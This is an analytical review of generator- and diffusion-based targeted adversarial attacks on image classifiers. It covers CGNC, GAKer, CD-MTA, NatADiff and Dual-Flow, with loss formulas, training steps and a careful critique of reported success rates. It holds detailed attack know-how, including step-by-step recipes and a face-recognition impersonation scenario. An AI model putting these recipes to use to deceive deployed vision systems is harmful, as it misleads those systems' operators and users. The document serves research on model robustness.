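A one-hot vector contains no information about what a class looks like. *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a vector from CLIP's text network. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained together on captioned images so that matching images and captions get similar vectors. The text network turns a phrase such as "a photo of a window screen" into 512 numbers, and related classes tend to get similar vectors.

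Their generator, CGNC, uses the text in two places.

- **In the encoder.** A small network, which Fang and colleagues call a purifier, reduces the 512 numbers to 16. The generator attaches these to every position of the picture's feature map, as in C-GSP, but repeats this each time the encoder shrinks the map.
- **In the decoder.** Two cross-attention layers bring in the original 512 numbers. With $z$ for the decoder's features and $e$ for the text vector, each layer computes

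$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V, \qquad Q = zW_q,\; K = eW_k,\; V = eW_v$$

Cross-attention normally weights several pieces of text, such as the words of a caption, differently for each part of the picture. Here each picture comes with a single text vector. If the layer compares each picture only with its own text, the softmax has one option and always gives it a weight of 1, so the layer adds the same class-dependent numbers at every position. The layer would still be a useful second way to supply the class information.

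The projection is again tanh and the loss is plain cross-entropy, so the text affects only the generator's input. CGNC still learns how to raise the score for window screens entirely from the surrogate's gradients.

### What the text adds

Fang and colleagues removed parts of CGNC in separate tests with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. Four victims appear both in those tests and in Yang and colleagues' results (VGG-16, GoogLeNet, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-201). These are the averages over the four:

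| Generator | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|
| C-GSP | 47.4% |
| CGNC with one-hot labels, no cross-attention | 57.4% |
| CGNC with one-hot labels and cross-attention | 54.7% |
| CGNC with text, no cross-attention | 59.2% |
| CGNC with text, no purifier | 53.2% |
| Full CGNC | 65.4% |

Replacing the labels with text gains almost 11 points with cross-attention but less than 2 without it, so the text helps mainly through the decoder. Cross-attention doesn't help without text, and feeding text into the encoder without the purifier worsens the results.

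Even without text, using one-hot labels and no cross-attention, CGNC is 10 points ahead of C-GSP, which is more than half of its full lead. CGNC also trains on augmented copies of the images, which raised TTP's average considerably, uses a learning rate ten times higher than C-GSP's, and attaches the class information several times. Any of these differences could explain the 10 points.

The size of CGNC's overall lead is also uncertain. Fang and colleagues highlight a gain of 21.46 points from ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121, with C-GSP at 64.20% and CGNC at 85.66%. But Yang and colleagues reported the 64.20% for a different victim, DenseNet-201. CGNC reached 82.69% on DenseNet-201, a gain of 18.5 points.

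The choice of baseline figures matters even more when Inception-v3 is the source model. In Fang and colleagues' table, C-GSP reaches 46.6% on Inception-v4 and 36.7% on Inception-ResNet-v2, while CGNC reaches 59.4% and 48.1%. Yang and colleagues had reported 66.9% and 66.6% for C-GSP on networks with the same names, both higher than CGNC's results. The two groups may have used different trained copies of these networks. With Yang and colleagues' figures, CGNC's average lead shrinks from 10.1 points to 1.7.

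Fang and colleagues also ran both methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which gives the safest comparison. C-GSP averaged 44.3% from Inception-v3 and 39.2% from ResNet-152, while CGNC averaged 54.1% and 58.8%. Their C-GSP generators reached only 84% and 89% on the surrogates themselves, compared with the 93% that Yang and colleagues reported, so even these gains for CGNC may be slightly too large.

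CGNC handles many classes better than C-GSP, leading it by 14.7 points at 200 classes per generator with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Fang and colleagues estimate that five CGNCs with 200 classes each match 20 C-GSP generators with 50 each. If each CGNC trains for ten passes over ImageNet, as their eight-class version did, covering all 1,000 classes would take 50 passes, or 100 counting the augmented copies. TTP would need about 1,560 passes.

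However, the training set can't be much smaller without a large drop in success. With a quarter of ImageNet's training images, the eight-class CGNC averaged 37.9% success for attacks crafted on ResNet-152, compared with 58.4% with all of them. Success still rose steeply between three-quarters of the set and the full set.

Against vision transformers, CGNC reached 59.9% on DeiT-B but only 19.5% on ViT-B/16 from ResNet-152. C-GSP reached 35.6% and 11.8%.

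### Specialising a shared generator

An attacker who cares about only a few classes can train a shared generator first and then fine-tune a copy for each class. Fang and colleagues fix the text at a phrase such as "a photo of a sea lion" and continue training for five passes. During this stage they also erase random patches of the perturbation, as TTAA does, removing about a fifth of it.

These are the averages over eight classes and six victims:

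| Surrogate | Shared CGNC | Fine-tuned per class | Fine-tuned with erased patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 52.8% | 60.5% | 70.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 58.4% | 62.4% | 68.8% |

Specialising in one class raised success by 8 and 4 points, and erasing patches during training added another 10 and 6. Sharing a generator among eight classes therefore lowers success fairly little, and much of a specialised CGNC's gain comes from erasing patches, which could also be used to train a shared generator. Fine-tuning without erased patches lowered success on some classes. For "hand-held computer", success from Inception-v3 fell from 51.1% to 42.7%, which suggests that the generator overfitted the surrogate.

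Fang and colleagues say that fine-tuning a copy of CGNC for each of eight classes saves over 100 training passes compared with training eight generators from scratch. But their passes appear to cover all 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, while TTP's covered 50,000, so fine-tuning the eight copies probably processes more pictures than training eight TTP generators. The large savings come from using the shared generator without fine-tuning.

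### Newer generators on the same test

*Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* uses erased patches in the main training and replaces CLIP's list of numbers with a 4 × 64 × 64 array. Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image model, produces this array from the class name, in the compressed form it uses to represent images before drawing them. The generator merges the array with its features for the input picture, position by position. The stated reason for using an array is that a one-dimensional description loses the layout and detail of an object, such as the pointer of a barometer.

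*Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) builds the generator itself from a pretrained diffusion model. The table gives average success over the same eight classes and six victim models. The methods in the first three rows use one generator per class.

| Method | Generators | From Inception-v3 | From ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 8 | 45.1% | 40.7% |
| TTP | 8 | 31.1% | 60.1% |
| Fine-tuned CGNC | 8 | 70.0% | 68.8% |
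| C-GSP | 1 | 51.1% | 47.0% |
| CGNC | 1 | 52.8% | 58.4% |
| Generator with 2D class array | 1 | 68.9% | 64.3% |
| Dual-Flow | 1 | 74.0% | 70.8% |

Dual-Flow's single network outperforms eight specialised CGNCs, so sharing one network across target classes no longer looks like a handicap at this scale. Much of its lead may come from the pretrained model, which is far larger than the other generators and already contains a lot of information about how the classes look.

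The 2D class array adds 6 points from Inception-v3 and 4 from ResNet-152. In an ablation that kept the erased patches but put CLIP's text back in place of the array, the generator still averaged 62.7% and 60.0%, respectively. Most of the 16-point lead over CGNC from Inception-v3 therefore comes from the other changes, most likely the erased patches, since using CGNC's own way of erasing patches lowered the average by 9 points.

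All of these generators train with ordinary cross-entropy. Dividing the logits by 5 to prevent saturation greatly improved single-class generators, but its effect on a shared generator is harder to predict. Saturation may help there, because classes the generator already handles well contribute little gradient, so the weight updates come mostly from the harder classes.

The newer results cover only eight target classes, so they don't show how well these designs would work with hundreds. Adding a class also requires further training, unless an example image specifies the target, as in *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025).

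## Generators for target classes they were not trained on

A generator that takes a class label as input can only target classes it was trained on. In C-GSP, the one-hot label vector selects one column of weights in the mapping network. If "window screen" was not a training class, its column never received a gradient and still holds its random starting values. A class from outside ImageNet has no entry in the vector. In *Any Target Can be Offense*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained C-GSP on 200 ImageNet classes and targeted the other 800. The attack succeeded on at most 0.15% of images, about the rate expected by chance.

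Describing the class in words helps only a little. CLIP can encode any phrase, so CGNC gets a meaningful input for "window screen" even if it never trained on that class. But CGNC learned to turn text into perturbations only from its training phrases, and the text doesn't contain the visual features that the surrogate responds to. *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* trained CGNC on the same 200 classes with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and victim models then predicted the unseen target class for 0.2% to 2.1% of pictures, depending on the victim. The class arrays in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* also start from the class's label and would probably have the same problem.

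A photograph of a window screen contains visual features of that class. A generator that has learned to copy features from one picture into another could therefore, in principle, copy the features of any class, given a photograph of it. The Activation Attack also started from a single target photograph, but it had to optimise each perturbation separately.

### GAKer, step by step

Sun and colleagues' generator, GAKer (generalized adversarial attacker), takes the image to perturb and a photograph of the target class.

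1. The attacker removes the surrogate's classification layer and freezes the rest. The surrogate turns the window-screen photograph into one feature vector, which has 2,048 numbers if the surrogate is ResNet-50.
2. A small trainable network transforms this vector.
3. The generator is a UNet, a network that shrinks a picture and enlarges it again, with shortcuts between the two halves. At each of its residual blocks, a further linear layer resizes the vector, and the block combines it with its features for the viaduct picture.
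4. The UNet outputs a complete picture, and clipping brings every pixel value to within ε of the original.
5. During training, the surrogate turns the clipped picture into a feature vector as well, and the loss compares the two vectors.

Let $F$ be the surrogate without its classification layer, $x$ the original picture, $x'$ the perturbed one and $x_t$ the target photograph. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = D\big(F(x'), F(x_t)\big) + \alpha\, D\big(F(x'-x), F(x_t)\big), \qquad D(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

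with $\alpha = 0.5$. The first term is small when the two vectors point in the same direction. The surrogate's classification layer computes each logit by multiplying the vector by that class's weights, so a picture whose vector points the same way as the window screen's gets nearly the same ranking of classes. The loss can therefore lead to the label "window screen" without using the label. In the second term, the surrogate processes the perturbation alone, as if it were a picture, and the generator has to make that resemble the target too.

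### Success on 200 training classes and 800 others

Sun and colleagues trained GAKer for 20 epochs on 200 classes, using the 325 photographs with the lowest classification loss from each. To get classes with dissimilar features, they started with a random class and repeatedly added the one least similar to those already chosen. Compared with choosing classes at random, this raised success on the training classes by 16.5 points for transfer from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152. The table gives targeted success rates at ε = 16 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

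| Victim | 200 training classes | 800 unseen classes | Unseen as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 96.6% | 41.7% | 43% |
| ResNet-152 | 83.4% | 23.1% | 28% |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.0% | 23.8% | 29% |
| VGG-19 | 82.2% | 26.0% | 32% |
| Inception-v3 | 34.3% | 5.9% | 17% |
| DeiT | 50.3% | 5.0% | 10% |
| ViT | 20.8% | 1.4% | 7% |

(The text of the paper gives 41.69% as the result on VGG-19, but its table shows that this is the surrogate's own rate.)

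Conditioning on an image instead of a label does little to reduce attack success on the training classes. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ESMA, a label-conditioned generator that covers the same 200 classes, averages 56.5% over the seven victim models that Sun and colleagues tested, against 53.3% for GAKer. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, GAKer does much better than ESMA.

On unseen classes, GAKer loses more than half of its success on the surrogate, about 70% on ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, 83% on Inception-v3 and 90% or more on the transformers. The generator's lack of training on those classes accounts for only part of this loss. For each training class, Sun and colleagues used the photograph with the lowest classification loss in the training set as the target image, while for each unseen class they drew one at random from ten clear validation photographs. The 200 training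 classes were also unusually distinct from one another, which presumably makes them easier to hit than the remaining 800. Holding out classes at random and choosing target images the same way for both groups would have made the comparison fairer.

Success also varies widely among the unseen classes. Sun and colleagues report success rates above 50% for most of them, apparently on the surrogate. The average on the surrogate is 41.7%, so the remaining classes must average below about 33%.

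They also tested two multimodal language models, Qwen-VL and LLaVA, by asking whether each picture contained the target class. For unseen classes, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Qwen-VL answered yes on 52.6% of perturbed pictures and LLaVA on 56.5%, compared with 8.2% and 7.0% of unperturbed ones. This is a much easier test than choosing one label out of 1,000. Qwen-VL failed to recognise the original class on only 33.8% of the perturbed pictures, so on at least 18.8% of them it said that both classes were present.

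### CD-MTA

GAKer still needs the surrogate after training, to encode the target photograph. That surrogate had learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including the 800 that GAKer treats as unseen. *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi) argues that this largely explains GAKer's success on those classes. The paper's generator, CD-MTA (Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Attack), uses the surrogate only during training.

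One trainable encoder processes both pictures and turns each into a feature map with 56 × 56 positions. The generator then normalises the features of the viaduct picture, $z_s$, and rescales them with numbers that small convolutions compute from the target's features, $z_t$:

$$z_s \leftarrow \gamma(z_t) \odot \frac{z_s - \mu_s}{\sigma_s} + \beta(z_t)$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation over the channels at each position. Since $\gamma$ and $\beta$ also vary by position, they preserve the target's layout, whereas GAKer reduces the target photograph to a single vector. A decoder turns the result into a perturbation, and blurring and clipping follow.

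The main loss is one minus the cosine similarity between two feature maps at a middle layer $l$ of the surrogate:

$$\mathcal{L}_{feat} = 1 - \frac{f_l(x') \cdot f_l(x_t)}{\lVert f_l(x')\rVert\,\lVert f_l(x_t)\rVert}$$

This loss is close to the Activation Attack's, which hardly worked on ImageNet. Gonçalves and colleagues argue that comparing position by position is fair here because the generator aligns the perturbation with the target's layout. But the Activation Attack also optimised toward the target's layout, so alignment can't be the whole explanation. The training probably matters more. The generator trains on a different random pair of pictures each time, over 50 epochs, and has to learn to add features in a way that works for all of them, while the Activation Attack optimises for ten steps on one pair.

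A second, smaller loss compares the features that the generator's own encoder extracts from the perturbed image with those it extracts from the target. Without the main loss, the attack fails completely. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50, adding the second loss raises the success rate from 7.9% to 15.1% on DeiT and from 4.1% to 8.9% on ViT, but it makes little difference on the convolutional victim models.

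CD-MTA trained on the same 200 classes as GAKer. These are the targeted success rates on the 800 unseen classes, averaged over the six victims that both papers tested with each surrogate:

| Surrogate | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.1% | 14.2% | 26.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.0% | 13.8% | 26.3% |
| VGG-19 | 0.7% | 6.0% | 17.1% |

The GAKer averages use Sun and colleagues' figures. Gonçalves and colleagues reprint most of these correctly, but for transfer from VGG-19 they give 2.28% on ViT, which is GAKer's result on CLIP, and 10.20% on DeiT, which is its average over all networks. The correct figures are 0.51% on ViT and 2.55% on DeiT.

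CD-MTA's large lead over GAKer may be partly due to the networks tested. GAKer's figures come from its own paper, not a rerun, so the victim networks may have had different weights. With ResNet-50 as the source model, GAKer scored 23% to 26% on ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, while CD-MTA scored 56.9% on ResNet-152 and 34.6% and 33.4% on the other two. Either a different loss or different weights could explain this difference in pattern.

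The group also trained CD-MTA on each block of ResNet-50 in turn. Layers with a 14 × 14 feature map worked best for unseen classes, and the choice of block among them made little difference. Earlier layers, the 7 × 7 layers and the logits all did worse. Single-layer FDA also worked best in the 14 × 14 stage, after the 12th of 16 blocks. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that deeper layers are too closely tied to the surrogate's dataset and classes. Wang and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that intermediate features have more in common across architectures than the final logits do.

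*AIM* (2025), another generator that takes a guiding image, uses two losses. One compares the logits for the perturbed image with those for the guiding image, and the other compares the two images' features from a middle layer. CD-MTA's ablation suggests that the logit loss would help little with unseen classes, though it may well help with classes the generator was trained on.

### Training data shared with the victim

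Several earlier targeted attacks are presented as working across domains because their generators train on paintings or other unrelated pictures. Gonçalves and colleagues object that these attacks still use the victim's training data, because the loss depends on a surrogate trained on it. CDA also uses that data's labels, and TTP and CGNC use its photographs to learn what the target classes look like. Gonçalves and colleagues make the same objection to FDA and TTAA, although Wang, Yang and colleagues designed TTAA partly to transfer across domains. In all of these tests, the surrogate and the victims were trained on ImageNet, so the attacker knew the victim's classes and had the photographs that defined them.

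The objection to the word "cross-domain" is correct, but it doesn't make the published success rates wrong. Most of these papers explicitly assume that the attacker has the victim's dataset. The comparisons between methods also remain valid, since all of the methods have this advantage. However, the rates don't show how well the attacks would work on a network with private training data.

How much published success rates would fall against a private classifier depends on what is private. In the subset tests by Inkawhich and colleagues, FDA(5)+xent lost only a fifth of its success when the surrogate and the victim shared most classes but no photographs, so sharing photographs seems to matter fairly little. Knowing the classes matters much more, since CGNC's success fell to around 1% on unseen classes. An attack on a private classifier of ordinary objects might keep much of its published success,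 while an attack on a classifier of unfamiliar categories might keep almost none.

The same objection applies to CD-MTA's own results on the 800 unseen classes. The group writes that the attack relies on no pretrained information about the target class, but the generator learned from losses in the feature space of a surrogate trained on all 1,000 classes. The victim models were trained on the same photographs.

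### Seven other datasets

The tests on other datasets remove this advantage, because the generator and the surrogate are trained only on ImageNet and each victim is trained on a different dataset. In this setting the attacker needs one picture of the target class, a requirement that Gonçalves and colleagues consider realistic. For example, someone who wants to impersonate a person to a face-recognition system presumably has a photograph of that person.

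These are the targeted success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The rates for birds, aircraft and cars are averages over three victim models, and the others are from one victim each. The last column shows CD-MTA trained without its main loss, which doesn't steer victims toward the target class and so gives a rough baseline for a failed attack.

| Victim's dataset | Classes | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA | CD-MTA without main loss |
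|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 200 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% | 0.1% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 100 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 15.0% | 0.2% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9.9% | 3.6% | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 10 | 10.2% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 9.9% | 2.0% | 19.3% | 6.9% |

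The most convincing results are on birds, aircraft and cars, where CD-MTA succeeds on roughly one picture in ten, many times the baseline rate, even though the surrogate was not trained to tell one aircraft model from another. The highest single success rate is 21.1%, on an aircraft classifier.

On the ten-class datasets, an attack would score about 10% if the victim gave every attacked picture the same label or if the perturbation scattered the labels at random. CGNC's results, all close to 10%, look no better than that. CD-MTA's 11.8% on CIFAR-10 is hardly better, and its 6.7% on STL-10 is lower. CD-MTA clearly steers the victim only on SVHN. Its headline lead of 17.26 points in this setting is also from SVHN, but that is measured against GAKer's 2.0%. Against CGNC's 9.9%, the lead is about 9 points.

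Training the generator against VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 together raised success by about 10 points on the unseen ImageNet classes and by 4 or 5 on the birds, aircraft and cars.

Gonçalves and colleagues write that only untargeted attacks had previously been possible across datasets. They overlook the 2021 targeted attacks in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, whose surrogate models shared no classes with the victim models and had not been trained on any of the victims' data.

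### Where the information about the class sits

The generator's weights contain no information about a class it never trained on. When GAKer makes DenseNet-121 output such a class on 23.8% of pictures, the information about that class must come from the target photograph and the surrogate's representation of it. The generator supplies a general method for adding such features to a picture, which it seems to learn from training on many classes. GAKer did poorly on unseen classes after training on 10 or 50 classes, but after training on 500 it made the surrogate output the unseen target class on 49.5% of pictures.

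GAKer succeeds much more often on its training classes than on unseen ones, which suggests that it stores patterns for the training classes as well as copying features. A generator that only copied features would do equally well on both groups, if the photographs and classes were equally easy. The stored patterns also seem to transfer better. For training classes, GAKer's success rate on DenseNet-121 is 85% of its rate on the surrogate, compared with 57% for unseen classes. A single photograph probably includes features that ResNet-50 responds to and other networks don't, while training on hundreds of photographs of a class favours the features they share.

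Gonçalves and colleagues looked for stored patterns more directly. They used each method to target unseen classes with 40,000 pictures, then measured what share of the mislabelled pictures were classified as one of the 200 training classes. The share was about 20% for random noise, as expected if errors spread evenly over 1,000 classes. It was about 30% for CGNC and GAKer, and close to the noise level for CD-MTA. They conclude that CD-MTA doesn't overfit its training classes, but it's unclear whether the mislabelled pictures include those classified as the intended target. If they do, CD-MTA's many successes lower its share, because they all fall in unseen classes, and its failures could be as biased toward the training classes as GAKer's. The paper gives no success rates for CD-MTA on the 200 training classes, which would have been a simpler check.

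CD-MTA's results on aircraft and cars show that copying can work to some extent even when the surrogate was not trained on the target class. But success there is much lower than on most of the convolutional ImageNet victims, so targeting the 800 classes probably works partly because the surrogate had learned to separate them. The datasets also differ in many other ways, though, such as image style and how similar their classes are. To isolate the surrogate's contribution, one could train a new ResNet-50 on only the 200 classes, build CD-MTA on it, and attack the usual ImageNet victims with the other 800 as targets.

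## Diffusion and flow models as a source of natural-looking targeted images

The generators described so far start with random weights and have to learn from a surrogate, and sometimes from photographs, how to add a window screen's features to a picture. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion can already draw window screens, so several attacks build on them instead. Many of these attacks also drop the pixel budget and require only that the result look natural, which makes them unrestricted attacks. Their success rates are harder to interpret because a picture that may change freely can end up showing the target class, in which case the victim model is correct to output that class.

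### A diffusion model as a prior

To train a diffusion model, one mixes a picture $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportions,

$$x_k = \alpha_k x_0 + \beta_k \epsilon$$

and a network learns to predict the noise from the mixture $x_k$ and the noise level $k$. To draw a new picture, one starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps. The network can also take in a prompt such as "a tiger", which leads the steps toward pictures of tigers. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the picture, its latent code, and a decoder turns the final code into pixels.

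The steps can also be deterministic, with no fresh randomness. The network then gives a velocity at every noise level (the direction and speed at which the picture should change), and following these velocities turns noise into an image. The path from noise to image is called a flow. Following it backwards from a photograph, which researchers call inversion, gives the noisy code that would produce that photograph.

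A diffusion model can serve as a prior over plausible images because its sampling steps nearly always produce something that resembles its training images. The attacker adds the requirement that a classifier output the target class, and the diffusion model keeps the search among natural-looking images. To meet this requirement, the attacker can change the latent code of an existing photograph, the sampling steps, or the diffusion model's weights.

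### Optimising the latent code of a photograph

DiffAttack, which Jianqi Chen and colleagues introduced, starts from a real photograph. The attacker inverts it to a noisy latent code $z$, then adjusts the code by gradient steps until the picture drawn from it fools the surrogate. In outline, a targeted version solves

$$\min_z \; J\big(D(z),\, y_t\big) + \lambda\, d\big(D(z),\, x\big)$$

where $D$ runs the remaining drawing steps and decodes the result, $J$ is the surrogate's loss toward the target class, and $d$ measures how far the new picture has moved from the photograph $x$. The pixels change only through the diffusion model, so the changes tend to be ones that it can draw, such as different fur or a sharper edge, and not a faint grain over the whole picture.

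Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, ran DiffAttack as a targeted attack, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 30 optimisation steps per picture. It reached the target class on 84.2% of pictures on the surrogate, but on an average of only 1.3% across five ordinary victim models. ACA, a related attack in the latent space, reached 6.0% on the surrogate and 0.3% on the victims. These transfer rates are no better than those of the ten-step momentum attack on the pixels, although the test pictures differ. A natural-looking change can evidently overfit one network as easily as an unnatural one, because the diffusion model only limits how the change looks, while the surrogate alone guides it toward the target class.

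### Steering the drawing steps with a classifier

AdvDiff, which Dai, Liang and Xiao published in 2024, needs no photograph to start from. It draws a new picture of the source class and lets a classifier's gradient bend each step toward the target class. Let $\epsilon(x_k)$ be the noise predicted without a prompt and $\epsilon(x_k, y_s)$ the noise predicted with a prompt for the source class. The difference $v_s = \epsilon(x_k, y_s) - \epsilon(x_k)$ says how the prompt changes the step, and AdvDiff uses the noise estimate

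$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_k) + \omega\, v_s - s\,\beta_k\, \nabla_{x_k} \log p(y_t \mid x_k)$$

where $\omega$ sets the strength of the prompt and $s$ the strength of the classifier. The formula treats the source class and the target class as two labels of one picture, independent of each other once the picture is given. The probability of all three together is then a product, $p(y_s \mid x)\,p(y_t \mid x)\,p(x)$, and taking the logarithm turns it into separate pulls toward the source class, the target class and natural pictures. Nothing in this product rules out a picture that shows both classes.

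In practice, though, *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) found that pictures generated with and without the classifier's gradient hardly differ. As in a plain iterative attack, the gradient leads to a small region near a natural picture where the classifier makes mistakes. A picture of a tiger, for example, still looks like one because the gradient has added only a nearly invisible perturbation.

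NatADiff tries to make the classifier's errors resemble the ones that occur without any attack. When a network mislabels an ordinary photograph, the picture often contains something that tends to accompany the wrong class. One ResNet-50 error that Collins and colleagues show is a school bus beside snowbanks, which the network labelled a snowplough. NatADiff therefore steers toward pictures with features of both classes:

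$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_k) + (1-\mu)\,\omega\, v_s + \mu\,\rho\, v_{st} - s\,\beta_k\, g$$

$v_{st}$ is the change that a prompt naming both classes makes, such as "toilet paper and tiger", $g$ is the classifier's gradient scaled to length one, and $\mu$ is the share of the prompt weight that goes to the mixed prompt. Collins and colleagues set $\omega$ and $\rho$ to 7.5 and $\mu$ to 0.2, so the tiger prompt has weight 6 and the mixed prompt 1.5. With $\mu = 0$, the prompts work as they do in AdvDiff.

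Three further changes make the classifier's gradient more useful:

- The classifier never trained on noisy pictures, so it receives the model's current estimate of the finished picture, $(x_k - \beta_k \hat\epsilon)/\alpha_k$, instead of $x_k$.
- It scores several rotated, cropped or shifted copies of this estimate, and the attacker averages the logits. This weakens the pull toward fragile perturbations.
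- At some noise levels, the attacker adds noise back and repeats the step five times, which gives the model a chance to repair damage done by the gradient.

Generating one image takes about 103 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card. If the surrogate doesn't output the target class, the attacker regenerates the image with a stronger gradient, up to five times in all.

Half of the NatADiff experiments assign each picture a random target, but Collins and colleagues count every misclassification as a success. All their rates are therefore error rates and give no evidence on targeted transfer.

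The error rates are also hard to interpret on their own. A generated picture's only correct label is its prompt, and diffusion models don't always draw what an ImageNet label means. For example, the prompt "crane" may produce a machine when the label means the bird. For their version of AdvDiff with random targets, Collins and colleagues report that every unseen victim mislabels 26% to 40% of the pictures, whichever of three surrogates supplied the gradient. The same victims mislabel about 6% of real photographs. That the rates vary so little across surrogates and victims suggests that a good part of the errors come from the generated pictures and not from the attack. The error rate on pictures generated without any classifier would be a better baseline than the rate on real photographs. This problem would affect a targeted success rate much less.

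### Replacing the photograph with a concept

Zhang and colleagues do report targeted rates. Their attack uses a classifier's gradient to steer the drawing steps, as AdvDiff does, but the prior is a diffusion model fine-tuned on one particular object. They describe every attack as drawing samples from a product of two distributions:

$$p_{adv}(x) \;\propto\; p(y_t \mid x)^{c}\; p_{dis}(x)$$

The first factor is large where the surrogate outputs the target class, and $c = 30$ sets its weight. The second, $p_{dis}$, is large for pictures that still count as the original. In an ordinary attack with a distance limit, $p_{dis}$ is concentrated around one photograph. Zhang and colleagues spread it over a concept, such as one particular corgi in any pose, from any angle and against any background. A wider $p_{dis}$ overlaps more with the first factor, so a picture that makes both factors large is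 easier to find.

The steps for the corgi are these.

1. The attacker takes about five photographs of the dog and fine-tunes a text-to-image model on them.
2. A language model writes varied prompts, and the text-to-image model draws 30 more pictures of the same dog in new settings.
3. The attacker fine-tunes a second diffusion model on the enlarged set. This model is $p_{dis}$, and the training takes about eight hours per object.
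4. The attacker draws ten pictures with the surrogate's gradient steering the steps, at about 75 seconds each, and keeps the one for which the surrogate ranks the target class highest.

In the last step, the surrogate often ranks the target first for several pictures. A cautious rule then keeps the picture with the lowest target probability, and an aggressive rule keeps the one with the highest.

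The test used 26 objects and 30 target classes, giving 780 pictures per method, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. In this table, "one photograph" is ProbAttack, an earlier method that fine-tunes the diffusion model on a single picture. Each cell gives the targeted success rate, followed in brackets by the share of pictures for which the target is among the victim's top five labels.

| Victim | ACA | DiffAttack | One photograph | Concept, cautious | Concept, aggressive |
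|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 6.0% (10.6%) | 84.2% (90.6%) | 59.2% (72.8%) | 97.8% (99.9%) | 97.8% (99.9%) |
| ResNet-152 | 0.4% (1.9%) | 1.8% (8.3%) | 0.8% (3.3%) | 0.3% (2.8%) | 1.8% (8.7%) |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.3% (2.1%) | 1.7% (7.4%) | 0.5% (4.0%) | 0.3% (3.8%) | 2.8% (11.5%) |
| VGG-19 | 0.3% (1.7%) | 1.7% (4.4%) | 0.4% (2.4%) | 0.0% (2.1%) | 1.2% (4.4%) |
| Inception-v3 | 0.1% (1.4%) | 0.9% (3.1%) | 0.5% (2.6%) | 0.0% (1.3%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
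| EfficientNet-B7 | 0.3% (1.7%) | 0.4% (1.8%) | 0.0% (1.4%) | 0.1% (1.3%) | 1.2% (4.0%) |

Zhang and colleagues put the top-five rates in their main table because the ordinary rates were all low. For DiffAttack and the aggressive concept attack, the top-five rates are about four times the ordinary ones. The aggressive concept attack averages 1.7% over the five victim models and DiffAttack 1.3%, a difference of about three images in 780. With MobileNet-v2 or ViT-B as the surrogate, no method exceeded 1.8% on any victim model.

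With one draw per target instead of ten, widening the concept raises the success rate on the surrogate from 26.0% for one photograph to 81.4%. It also moves the target class up in other networks' rankings. ResNet-152 ranked the target among its top 100 labels on 43.9% of pictures, against 21.8% for one photograph and about 10% by chance. But Zhang and colleagues' theorem concerns only the overlap between $p_{dis}$ and the pictures to which one network gives the target class high probability. Another network can still give the target class almost no probability on a picture drawn from that overlap, and the table shows that this is usually the case.

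### Dual-Flow, a generator built from two flows

Dual-Flow uses the usual perturbation budget of ε = 16 and needs no surrogate model after training, so it is a perturbation generator like CGNC. Chen and colleagues build it from a pretrained Stable Diffusion model in three stages.

1. **Forward flow.** The attacker runs a photograph a quarter of the way toward noise along Stable Diffusion's own flow, in six steps and without a prompt.
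2. **Reverse flow.** A second set of velocities brings the result back to a clean picture in six more steps. This network begins as a copy of the first. Training changes it only through LoRA, a small set of extra weights attached to the frozen network, and it takes in CLIP's text vector for a phrase such as "a photo of a sea lion".
3. **Clipping.** Every pixel value that has moved more than 16 from the original goes back to the limit.

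With $v_\phi$ for the original velocities, $v_\theta$ for the adapted ones and $\delta$ for the step size, each step is

$$x_{k+\delta} = x_k + \delta\, v_\phi(x_k, k), \qquad x_{k-\delta} = x_k - \delta\, v_\theta(x_k, k, y_t)$$

If both stages used the same velocities and no prompt, the second would retrace the first and return the original photograph, apart from small errors due to the step size. Any larger change comes from the prompt and the trained weights. Because the forward flow stops early, the picture keeps its layout and colours while the reverse flow makes its content look more like a sea lion.

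Ordinary diffusion training produces a picture at any noise level by adding noise to a photograph. In the reverse flow, however, the pictures stop resembling noisy photographs once the adapted velocities differ from the original ones, so a network trained on noisy photographs would receive unfamiliar inputs in use. Chen and colleagues therefore train the network on the path it actually follows, a procedure they call cascading distribution shift training. For each photograph, the attacker draws a random target class, runs the forward flow, and then does the following at each of the six reverse steps.

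- The current velocity gives a direct guess at the finished picture, $\hat{x}_0 = x_k - k\, v_\theta(x_k, k, y_t)$.
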